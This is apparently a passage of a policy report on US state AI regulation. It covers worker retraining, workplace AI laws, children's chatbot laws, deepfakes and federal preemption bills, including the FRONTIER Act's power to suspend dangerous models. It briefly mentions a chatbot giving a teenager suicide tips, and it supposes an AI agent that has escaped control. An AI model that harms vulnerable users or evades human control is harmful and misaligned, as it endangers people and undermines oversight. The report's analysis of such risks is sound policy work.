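- policy opportunities and "potential principles" for governors to consider
- ways for state governments to use AI in their own workforces

Only the third part would fill the gap in the Council's worker principle, and even there the plan was to give governors options.

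At the March meeting, the advisors disagreed or were unsure about whether unemployment funds are the right buffer for displaced workers and how to keep a strategy from going out of date before it is finished. Several states were tracking which occupations are most exposed to AI or offering scholarships for short courses. Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged states to fund AI models, data centers and energy as public infrastructure, without expecting a quick return. Nvidia would profit from much of that spending, but workers who lose their jobs to software might not benefit.

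The association's other project is a $1 million partnership with RAISE US, a nonpartisan organization led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana. *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership* describes the partnership as a way to find and spread good policies, such as incentives for companies to retrain workers whose jobs are disappearing. At $5,000 per person, $1 million would train only 200 people, but it could be well spent on research if it kept even one state from paying for a program that doesn't work.

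The partners will present their findings at the association's meeting on February 18–20, 2027. Utah's legislature will then have about two weeks left in its annual session, so Cox could do little that year with any findings that require a new law.

Neither project settles who would pay for large-scale help. The association is working on that question separately with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group. According to *New American Opportunity Project to Address Debt, AI-Driven Economic Disruption* (Peck, 2026), the two organizations want policy options that expand opportunity for workers and repair the nation's finances. They plan to promote these options before the 2028 election.

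### North Carolina's plans

North Carolina Governor Josh Stein created the AI Leadership Council by executive order in September 2025, with the heads of the state's technology and commerce departments as co-chairs. The same order created the AI Accelerator, an office in the technology department. GovTech's *North Carolina Governor Creates AI Council, State Accelerator* reports that the Accelerator's staff would write definitions, a risk assessment and rules for AI governance. The order also outlined a program to train the public on AI and fraud, according to the technology department (NCDIT, 2025). The Accelerator deals mainly with how state agencies use AI, so a laid-off worker is more likely to notice the council's work.

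The roadmap from that group, released on July 1, 2026, has 17 goals. *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (North Carolina Governor's Office, 2026) says members from business, government, education and labor worked on the goals. The most ambitious proposal for workers is a statewide career transition program, due by December 2028. The state would use labor market data to find the workers most at risk, then connect them with employers, apprenticeships and short courses.

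For people still in work, the roadmap recommends partial unemployment benefits. Suppose a claims processing company in Raleigh needs a fifth less work from its 20 employees. It could lay off four people or put everyone on a four-day week. With the four-day week, someone who normally earns $1,000 a week and would qualify for a full unemployment benefit of $400 would get $800 in wages and $80 in benefits. In 2023, North Carolina legislators introduced bills to allow this.

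Such benefits suit a temporary slump better than a permanent change. If software has permanently taken over a fifth of a company's work, the company will still have more employees than it needs when the benefits run out. But the employees will have had some months to retrain while still employed, which is easier than retraining after a layoff.

The state also wants to change the notices that larger employers file before a mass layoff so that it can count the jobs AI eliminates. New York added a question about AI to its notices in 2025. But an employer may prefer to give another reason, and the notices don't cover small layoffs or jobs that companies stop filling. North Carolina could therefore report few losses to AI even if the pattern in the ADP data continued. The roadmap's other idea, collecting more detailed data on unemployment and college enrollment, seems more promising.

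EdNC's *New strategic roadmap from governor’s AI Leadership Council calls for more partnerships* (2026) lists further deadlines for North Carolina, which aims to offer free basic AI training in all 100 counties by June 2028 and short AI credentials by September 2028. A 2024 partnership with Google already gave all 58 of the state's community colleges free AI training programs. North Carolina State University's AI Academy has prepared more than 2,000 people for AI careers, or about 1 for every 2,500 workers in the state. That figure does not measure how many of them got better jobs, which is harder to determine.

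The co-chairs warn in their letter to Stein that the state will have to shift existing funds or find new ones to carry out most of the recommendations, and that the legislature's support will be crucial.

### Maryland, Indiana and Utah

Maryland and Utah belong to RAISE US's AI-Ready States program, along with Arkansas and Connecticut. The program promotes paid apprenticeships, short credentials that employers want, and incentives for companies to retrain their staff. Utah's part falls under what Cox calls the Pro-Human AI Initiative. The partnership announcement gives no budget, enrollment or results for any of the four states.

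Both states are building on older ideas. Since 2014 EARN Maryland has given grants to groups of employers in the same industry that design training together. In 2017 Holcomb, then governor of Indiana, launched Next Level Jobs, which paid tuition for certificates in fields with many vacancies and reimbursed companies up to $5,000 for each worker they trained. Companies know which skills they need, so grants to employers are unlikely to pay for useless courses. But some of the money will go to companies that would have trained the same people anyway.

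These programs were mostly a response to a shortage of workers. In June 2026 the National Governors Association (2026) released a study with Harvard's Project on Workforce on how state-funded initiatives in five states are filling labor shortages and raising people's earnings. A displaced worker may face the opposite problem of too few jobs. If AI has reduced the number of entry-level office jobs, training more people for them adds to the competition.

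### Whether retraining raises pay

Some training programs have raised participants' earnings. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that train people for jobs in a particular industry. Participants earned 14 to 39 percent more than the control group in the year after training. These programs had close ties to employers and helped people with problems such as child care. North Carolina's proposal includes both features.

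The programs also screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a state that opened a similar program to everyone might get worse results. Most participants had been earning low wages. A claims processor who earned $60,000 before her layoff could complete the same training, find work and still take a pay cut.

Ordinary federal job training has a weaker record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) reports on a national randomized trial of the main federal programs for adults and laid-off workers. After 30 months, the trial found no evidence that access to training funds had raised earnings. Personal help, such as career counseling, did raise earnings and cost less. States should therefore pay for counselors before they pay for thousands of places in AI courses, and measure what participants earn two or three years later.

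### A voice in how employers use AI

Workers have traditionally gained a voice through unions, but a governor can do little to make private companies bargain with them. Federal labor law has governed bargaining at most of these companies since 1935, and courts generally do not let states add their own bargaining duties. Maryland, for example, could not order a private warehouse to negotiate with a union before installing scheduling software.

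States have more freedom with their own employees. Maryland lets most of its state workers bargain collectively. North Carolina has barred its state and local governments from making contracts with unions since 1959, although the state's AI roadmap recommends giving workers input as employers adopt AI. Stein and Moore can both favor a "voice" for workers, but North Carolina's state employees have much less of one than Maryland's.

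States can still set minimum standards for all workers, unionized or not. Several have done this for hiring, surveillance and dismissal:

| State law | Enacted | What an employer must do | Limited to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, job interviews | 2020 | Get an applicant's signed consent before using facial recognition | Limited to facial recognition |
| New York, electronic monitoring | 2021 | Tell new employees in writing that it may monitor their calls, email or internet use | No |
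| California, warehouse quotas | 2021 | Disclose quotas, and not enforce any that prevent meal or rest breaks | No |
| Washington, ride-hailing drivers | 2022 | Let drivers appeal when it deactivates their accounts | No |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 2024 | Avoid AI that discriminates, and tell workers when it uses AI in decisions about them | Yes |

Most of these laws give workers information or a chance to object after the company has chosen its software. They offer less than the voice "in deployment" that Moore described, which suggests workers would have a say before that choice.

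Illinois's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions, so a worker does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. It also bans using zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic.

Suppose a warehouse in Joliet uses software that favors applicants who resemble its longest-serving employees. The software is not given applicants' race, but it recommends 30 percent of white applicants for an interview and 18 percent of Black applicants. A rejected applicant could file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later sue if that did not resolve the matter. The company would want to show that the software measured something relevant to the job. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much that matters, since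 the new provision does not explicitly provide that defense.

This protection has become more important since April 2025, when Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects alone. People can still bring such cases themselves under federal law, but without an agency's investigators they may struggle to get the data they need.

New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, and employers must publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Illinois's notice requirement has no such threshold, which should leave employers less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

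States have done less to limit surveillance, which Moore's framework for Maryland also addresses. Under New York's law, an employer that has given notice can monitor almost everything an employee does on a work computer. Fines start at $500, a small sum for a large company. California's quota law is stronger because it limits how a warehouse may use the data. A manager can still time every package but may not punish a worker who missed the quota because she stopped for lunch.

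In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice requirements would also cover harmless tools. He had a point that a company should not have to give legal notice for every scheduling program. But that was a reason to narrow the notice requirements and keep the rule on firing, which affects far fewer decisions and matters much more to the worker.

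### Whether preemption could reach a training program

A federal law that overrode state AI rules would probably not affect state training programs, because offering a free community college course doesn't regulate anyone. The White House also has no evident reason to object to these programs, since its own framework covers job training.

A state could face a legal challenge if it used training grants to control how companies use AI. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred employers from using state grants to promote or oppose unions. The Court held that California was using its grants to regulate labor relations in an area that Congress had left free of state control. If Congress barred states from regulating the use of AI, a company could make a similar argument against a grant that forbade it to replace any employee with software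 for two years. A rule that the company must repay a $5,000 training grant if it dismissed the worker it had just trained would be easier to defend, because it only protects the training the state paid for.

The workplace laws are more vulnerable. Under the White House's proposal, laws that apply to everyone would be safest, which helps New York's monitoring notice and California's warehouse rules. Illinois's law is at greater risk because it names AI. The governors would call it a rule on the use of AI because it binds employers, but Trump criticized Colorado's similar ban on algorithmic discrimination in his December 2025 order.

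If Congress overrode HB 3773, the rest of Illinois's civil rights law would still forbid discrimination in hiring. But the employer would no longer have to tell applicants that it used AI, so the woman rejected in Joliet might never learn that it had used software she could challenge.

Withholding federal money leaves the state law in force, but the state has to decide whether keeping it is worth losing the money. Trump's order threatened broadband money. Within constitutional limits, Congress could also attach conditions to job training grants, which in recent years have given states roughly $3 billion a year under the main federal workforce law.

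State lawmakers who met in Chicago in July, including Republican Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah, argued that states are better placed than Washington to help workers through retraining (Pluribus News, *Lawmakers tout states’ agility in responding to AI’s effects on labor market*, 2026). They may be right about who should design the courses, since employers in Provo and Baltimore need different skills. But states rely on federal money for much of this work. If Congress cut Illinois's training grants because of HB 3773, the law would still protect job applicants from biased software, but laid-off workers could lose their places in training courses.

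## Children: chatbots, fabricated images and schools

Children do not appear in Stanciuc's paraphrase of the six principles, although Moore mentioned them when he announced the principles. The principles therefore cover a state law that protects children only if it counts as a rule on the use of AI or falls under the first principle's general phrase about protecting people.

Cox argued this more fully in February 2026, when, according to Nextgov, he distinguished a company developing a model in competition with China from one selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." He said that he would get involved in the second situation, and that the Supreme Court would back him. Nine months later the Council made nearly the same distinction between development and use. Children are a good example for Cox's argument because states have long restricted sales of products such as alcohol and tobacco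 to minors.

### What teenagers do with chatbots

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person, and a similar share had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80 percent of users spent more time with their friends than with AI companions.

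The survey shows that the habit is common, but not whether chatbots make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers turn to chatbots. Common Sense Media also campaigns for restrictions on these products. McBain and colleagues' *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and reported a more favorable result. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those said it had helped. Advice can feel helpful and still be bad, but a law that drove all teenagers off chatbots would probably deprive some of them of support they value.

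The worst reported harms are individual cases. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. His parents have sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. Such cases show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail a vulnerable user, but they don't show how often this happens.

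### How California's SB 243 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers any operator that makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or office work, most simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

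The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of its intended purpose. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and discuss a user's feelings, so it probably qualifies, even though many people use it for homework.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl in Fresno signs up for a chatbot that plays a friendly older student, and gives her real age. The law protects her in several ways:

1. The operator must tell her that she is talking to AI. An adult gets this notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
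2. If she keeps chatting, a reminder must appear at least every three hours, by default, telling her to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
3. The operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If she expresses suicidal thoughts, it must refer her to a crisis service, such as a hotline. This rule protects adults too, and an operator without a protocol may not let its chatbot talk to anyone.
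4. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing her sexually explicit images or directly telling her to engage in sexual conduct.

The last rule is narrower than Cox's complaint. A chatbot may comply with it even if it flirts with her in writing for hours, as long as it doesn't produce an image or tell her to do anything.

If the operator breaks the law and injures her as a result, she can sue for her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. The law firm ZwillGen notes that she would not have to prove a financial loss. If she chatted for four hours on each of 30 nights and never got a reminder, a court that counted each night as a violation could award her $30,000. She would still have to show that the missing reminders harmed her, which could be difficult.

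From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. This will be some of the first public evidence of how often users express suicidal thoughts to these products. Companies will be hard to compare, though, because a high number could mean an operator has more users in distress or is better at noticing them.

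### Utah's therapy rule and Adam's Law

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers a smaller group of products. It applies to chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the company presents them as able to treat or help manage a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe they can. The chatbot must identify itself as AI before a user first gets access, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. The company generally may not sell health information that users share with the chatbot or use their messages to target ads at them.

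These protections apply at any age, and the privacy rules go further than SB 243, which has none for ordinary conversations. But this Utah law probably wouldn't cover the friendly older student from Fresno, even if a teenager confides in it, because nobody presents it as a therapist.

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). One that became law was California's SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law after Raine. In October 2025, Newsom had signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. CC News' *Governor Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025) describes advocates' "deep disappointment." Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which lets minors use chatbots but limits how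 long they can chat.

Lecher reports that the new law also requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents. This requirement could save a child whose parents had noticed nothing wrong. It could also discourage children from confiding in anyone or anything, or endanger a child by revealing their distress to the violent parent who caused it.

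| | SB 243 (California) | HB 452 (Utah) | SB 1119 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to sustain a relationship | Those that appear to offer therapy | Companion chatbots, with duties toward users under 18 |
| Main duties | Notices, self-harm protocol, limits on sexual content for minors | Notices, privacy, limits on advertising | Time limits, safety plans, alerts to parents |
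| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people | State consumer division, up to $2,500 per violation | Legal liability for companies that fail to act |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force since May 2025 | Signed in September 2026, not yet in force |

OpenAI supported SB 1119, but other companies resisted it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly's *SB 1119* hearing, the state Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the duties too prescriptive, the trade group TechNet complained of overlap with SB 243, and a group representing startups objected to disproportionate costs. The last two objections match the governors' fifth and sixth principles. The two laws do overlap, but California could fix that by merging them.

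### Finding out who is a child

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is under 18, so an operator can reduce its duties by never asking users their age. If the girl in Fresno had not given her age, the self-harm protocol would still have covered her, but she would not have been guaranteed break reminders.

SB 1119 removes that incentive. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The second option would avoid collecting identity documents but put time limits on adults, so most companies will probably try to determine ages.

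Software that estimates age from a face or from a person's writing sometimes mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. If a service had 100,000 users, including 10,000 minors, and its software misjudged 5 percent of each group, it would misclassify 500 minors and 4,500 adults. Nearly a third of the people it flagged as minors would be adults, who would have to accept the restrictions or prove their age, perhaps by uploading a driver's license. A company that stores those documents also gives thieves a reason to attack it.

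According to Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*, another California law, AB 1043, has parents enter a child's age without requiring photo ID. Unlike laws in Utah and Texas, it lets children download apps without a parent's consent. When the law takes effect in January 2027, apps will receive the child's age range, so a chatbot company will find it much harder to deny knowing that a user is a minor. The method is cheap and fairly private, but it fails if the parent enters the wrong age or the child borrows an adult's laptop.

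### Free speech

Companies can argue that a chatbot's words are speech, so the First Amendment limits how states can restrict them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question in that case.

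Two Supreme Court rulings suggest how far Cox's prediction holds. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court let Texas require age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. That ruling helps states that want to keep sexually explicit chatbots away from children. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the state could not create a new category of speech forbidden to children. A rule against chatbots discussing violence or despair with a teenager would resemble the video game law much more than the Texas law.

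California has reason to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* noted in 2025 that courts had already blocked two existing laws it cited. States answer that they are regulating how a product works, not which ideas it may express. This argument is convincing for break reminders and crisis referrals, which leave the chatbot free to discuss almost anything. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepted a similar argument in September 2025 when it let the state enforce most of a law limiting personalized social media feeds for minors. The states' argument is weaker for rules that bar particular content, as part of the self-harm protocol does.

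### Fabricated sexual images of minors

Laws against AI-made sexual images of children have much wider support than laws on chatbots. North Carolina's ban on sexual images of minors has expressly covered AI-made material since December 2024, and California's has since January 2025. The federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

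Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 1 in 8 knew someone who had been a target of deepfake nudes, and 1 in 17 said they had been targets themselves. The second figure could be too low, because victims may be reluctant to disclose this in a survey.

Whether the Constitution protects a fabricated image depends partly on whether it shows a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that appeared to show minors, because no child had been abused to make them. Governments can still punish people for obscene images. But in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI images of invented children at home, while letting charges of producing and distributing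 them proceed. The government appealed. A fabricated nude of a classmate is easier to prohibit, because it harms a real person.

The person who makes such an image is often a child too. If a 14-year-old boy in Raleigh uses an app to undress a photograph of a classmate, he could face a felony case in juvenile court while the company that sold him the app faces no penalty. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, targets such companies by strengthening enforcement against "nudify" apps. Minnesota's newer ban on the technology also targets them. A state that wants fewer images should prefer this approach, since one company can supply thousands of boys.

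### Limits on AI in schools

A school district can restrict AI in its classrooms and on its computers without a new state law. States have mostly told districts to adopt a policy or advised them on what to put in it. Ohio required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026. North Carolina's education department issued nonbinding guidance to schools in January 2024.

A California law that Newsom signed in September 2026 lets families opt out of school laptops, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Opting out is an imprecise way for worried parents to limit a child's use of AI, because the child also loses ordinary uses of a computer, such as typing an essay, and can still open a chatbot on a phone at home.

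School limits are also among the state AI rules least likely to be overridden if Congress acts. WDEF's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reports that the White House's exception for a state's own use of AI covers tools the state buys for education. A ban on chatbots in public school classrooms is a government's decision about its own services and places no duty on the developer.

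### What a child-safety exemption would cover

Supporters of preemption have repeatedly promised to spare laws that protect children, but the wording has changed each time. The failed Senate compromise of 2025 would have exempted state laws on children's online safety only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who negotiated the compromise with Cruz, abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children.

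Trump's December 2025 order told his staff not to propose preempting state AI laws on "child safety protections." The exemption in the March 2026 framework is narrower and would spare only "generally applicable" laws. The framework also asks Congress to write federal rules on parental controls, age checks, sexual exploitation and self-harm, according to the National Governors Association's summary. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported a broader White House statement that it would not target state laws that seek to protect children.

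SB 243's self-harm protocol is a good test of these promises because it protects both adults and children. Under the December wording, a court could find that the protocol concerns child safety and let California enforce it for everyone, or let the state enforce it only for minors. In the second case, California could require an operator to refer a suicidal 15-year-old to a hotline, but not a suicidal 19-year-old. The operator would then need to check users' ages, which the current rule does not require.

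The protocol would do worse under the March wording. SB 243 is hard to call generally applicable because it applies only to companion chatbots. Its rules for minors have the same problem, even though their whole purpose is to protect children. California would have to argue that the law was no "undue burden," and could point out that OpenAI had supported the stricter SB 1119. Utah's 2025 suit against Snapchat's owner, partly over the app's AI chatbot, would be much safer because, like the suits against OpenAI, it relies on general consumer laws.

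The draft behind the Great American AI Act might protect the protocol better than either exemption because, as Charles reports, it would leave states free to regulate the use of AI. The protocol regulates use, since it governs what happens when a Californian of any age tells a chatbot that she wants to die. If Congress preferred an exemption for children, it could cover SB 243 by exempting state laws that protect minors, even if those laws name AI and also protect adults.

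## When Congress may override state law

The governors want Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws, but the six principles, as Stanciuc reports them, do not specify when an override would be justified. According to Charles, the governors will judge any attempt at preemption by the association's standing Principles of Federalism (the federalism policy).

The National Governors Association adopted this policy in 1993 and has revised it nine times, most recently in September 2026. The current version lists AI, digital privacy and social media regulation among the areas where governors see new conflicts with the federal government. The association's executive committee, which includes all four leaders of the Council, can amend the policy.

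### The tests in the federalism policy

Under the policy, preemption "must be the exception rather than the rule." Congress should override state law only under these conditions:

1. The Constitution explicitly gives the federal government power over the subject.
2. The problem is national in scope, and states have proved unable to handle it alone or through regional compacts.
3. The national interest is at risk, and Congress clearly states that it intends to preempt state law.
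4. The override goes no further than a clearly stated national objective requires.
5. States may keep similar or stricter standards, and Congress accommodates earlier state laws where possible.
6. States may enforce the new national standard.

A federal AI law would easily pass the test of constitutional authority, because Congress may regulate interstate commerce and developers sell the same models in every state. It is harder to show that states cannot cope. The theft of a frontier model could threaten the whole country, but the three state frontier laws are too new for anyone to prove they have failed.

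The state laws show some early signs of weakness. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. He also argues that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a demanding audit program for out-of-state technology companies, partly because its law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for auditors. A federal regulator could do better, but only if it chose to, and Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety.

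The policy's test of clear intent is stricter than current law. Courts sometimes find that Congress preempted a state law without saying so, and they let federal agencies preempt state laws through valid regulations. Under the policy, nobody may presume preemption, and only an act of Congress can override a state law. The policy would therefore give the governors grounds to object if the Commerce Department tried to override Utah's chatbot rule by regulation.

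The policy also strongly discourages preemption in areas that states have traditionally governed, such as insurance, education, public safety, injury lawsuits and business regulation. California's rule on human review of denied care clearly falls under insurance, so under the policy Congress should hesitate before overriding it. But business regulation is so broad that it covers nearly every state AI law, including SB 53.

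The test on stricter standards is in effect a request for a federal floor. Published accounts of the AI principles mention no such request, but the governors make it indirectly by choosing this policy as their yardstick. The test gives California a better defense than the first AI principle does, because the state could keep enforcing stricter rules on developers even if the federal government took the lead. It may not protect future laws, though, since it applies to states that "have developed" stricter standards. A state that passed its first frontier law in 2028 would have to rely on another line in the policy, which requires a clearly articulated national interest before Congress displaces state laws that supplement a federal one.

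A separate test applies when the federal government uses funding to pressure states. The conditions should appear in a statute, relate to the program's purpose and be proportionate. Trump's threat to withhold broadband money over state AI laws fails at least the first requirement because he made it in an executive order.

The policy does not bind Congress or the courts. Governors can criticize a federal law, challenge it in court or decline to spend state resources enforcing it, but under the policy they should never suggest that a state can nullify it.

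### The Great American AI Act

The main bill that governors would have to judge by these tests began as a discussion draft. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill, Obernolte's office said that day. Bullock describes it as a real compromise. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted new federal duties for AI companies, and Trahan, who had favored more oversight, accepted broad preemption.

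The federal duties resemble those in the three state frontier laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large developers would publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, normally within 15 days. They would also hire a licensed auditor every six months. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these auditors would have to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate to prevent a catastrophe. Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged them inadequate.

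In exchange, states would lose authority over AI model development for three years. Section 121 of the draft would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Development covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate what happens after deployment, including how companies offer AI products and how people use them.

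Bullock reports that no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating." He expects courts to consider what a state law makes companies do, rather than only what it names as its subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat. Federal law barred states from adding their own slaughterhouse rules, and the Court reasoned that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state could not get around the AI draft by banning the sale of any model that a developer had not trained in a particular way.

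Some commentators think the clause would override only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly also override a Texas law that forbids developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Texas could still prosecute offenders under its general criminal laws, but the draft includes no child safety rules to replace that ban.

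The draft passes some of the governors' tests. It would be an act of Congress with an explicit preemption clause, and state attorneys general could seek court orders against developers that broke the federal rules. But states could not keep stricter standards, and the draft would suspend existing laws instead of accommodating them. It also seems to go further than its national objective requires, since preventing a catastrophe does not depend on suspending Texas's ban.

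### The narrower FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which supplies the legislative text for part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Two more representatives from each party joined them as sponsors. Obernolte's office described the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk.

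The bill's preemption clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that the bill limits preemption to what the federal government would itself regulate. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the preempted subjects as risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States would keep their authority to protect consumers and minors. According to PRIA, another tracking service, they would also keep general laws, rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, and rules for their own purchases.

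This is close to what the governors' necessity test requires, because Congress would take over only the subjects it wrote rules on. However, the word "new" is ambiguous. SB 53 could survive if "new" means obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, but if it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, California could lose the parts of SB 53 that go further.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million per day. No state has a similar form of public control.

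### Whether Congress will pass it

In September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. A day later, Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the committee might not vote on the bipartisan proposal until 2027, according to *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026).

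Obernolte was more hopeful on November 22, when he said that Congress could still finish the package that year. Charles reports that major pieces had moved through committee and were awaiting a House floor vote. But as of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed only that the House had referred the bill to two committees. Either the committees moved quickly after that, or Obernolte was counting other parts of the package.

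According to the latest accounts, from late November, the House had not yet voted on the package. Bills expire when a new Congress begins in January, so to become law in this Congress, the package would have to pass both chambers and reach the president within weeks. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, where the 2025 moratorium failed.

Preemption divides Republicans too. Chip Roy, a conservative representative from Texas, called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House favors preemption but dislikes strict federal requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan accepted preemption in exchange for those requirements, so she could hardly drop them.

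If the package fails, the next House could start again from either version of the preemption clause. That choice should matter more to the governors than the exact date of a vote, because the June version would override many more state laws.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

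Anthropic's bill would not require independent evaluators to have a license, whereas the June draft would license auditors and let the government revoke those licenses. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue an order blocking the model first and defend it afterward. Anthropic's approach better protects a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could be too slow if a dangerous agent had already escaped control.

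The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Until it does, it is unclear which state laws the bill would spare and whether it would meet the governors' tests.

### States act sooner, but their rules can conflict

Governors and their allies defend state AI laws mainly by arguing that states act sooner than Congress, know local harms better, and can try different rules. Each argument is stronger for laws on the use of AI than for laws on its development.

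The three state frontier laws are good evidence that state legislatures act sooner, since Congress has passed nothing comparable.

The president can move faster than any legislature, though. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, the order effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He argues that officials improvised with legal powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A federal statute could have given the company a way to contest the order, which state legislatures could not have provided.

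Critics of state action worry that many legislatures acting quickly produce conflicting rules. In its framework, quoted in the National Law Review, the White House calls for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones." Most differences between current AI laws are not true conflicts. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in all three frontier laws.

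State laws could still truly conflict. California's Adam's Law requires chatbot companies to alert parents when a child threatens self-harm. Suppose another state barred companies from revealing a teenager's conversations about mental health without the teenager's consent. A company could usually follow the law of the state where the child lives, but if a girl from Fresno threatened to hurt herself while visiting her father in the other state, the company might have to break one of the two laws.

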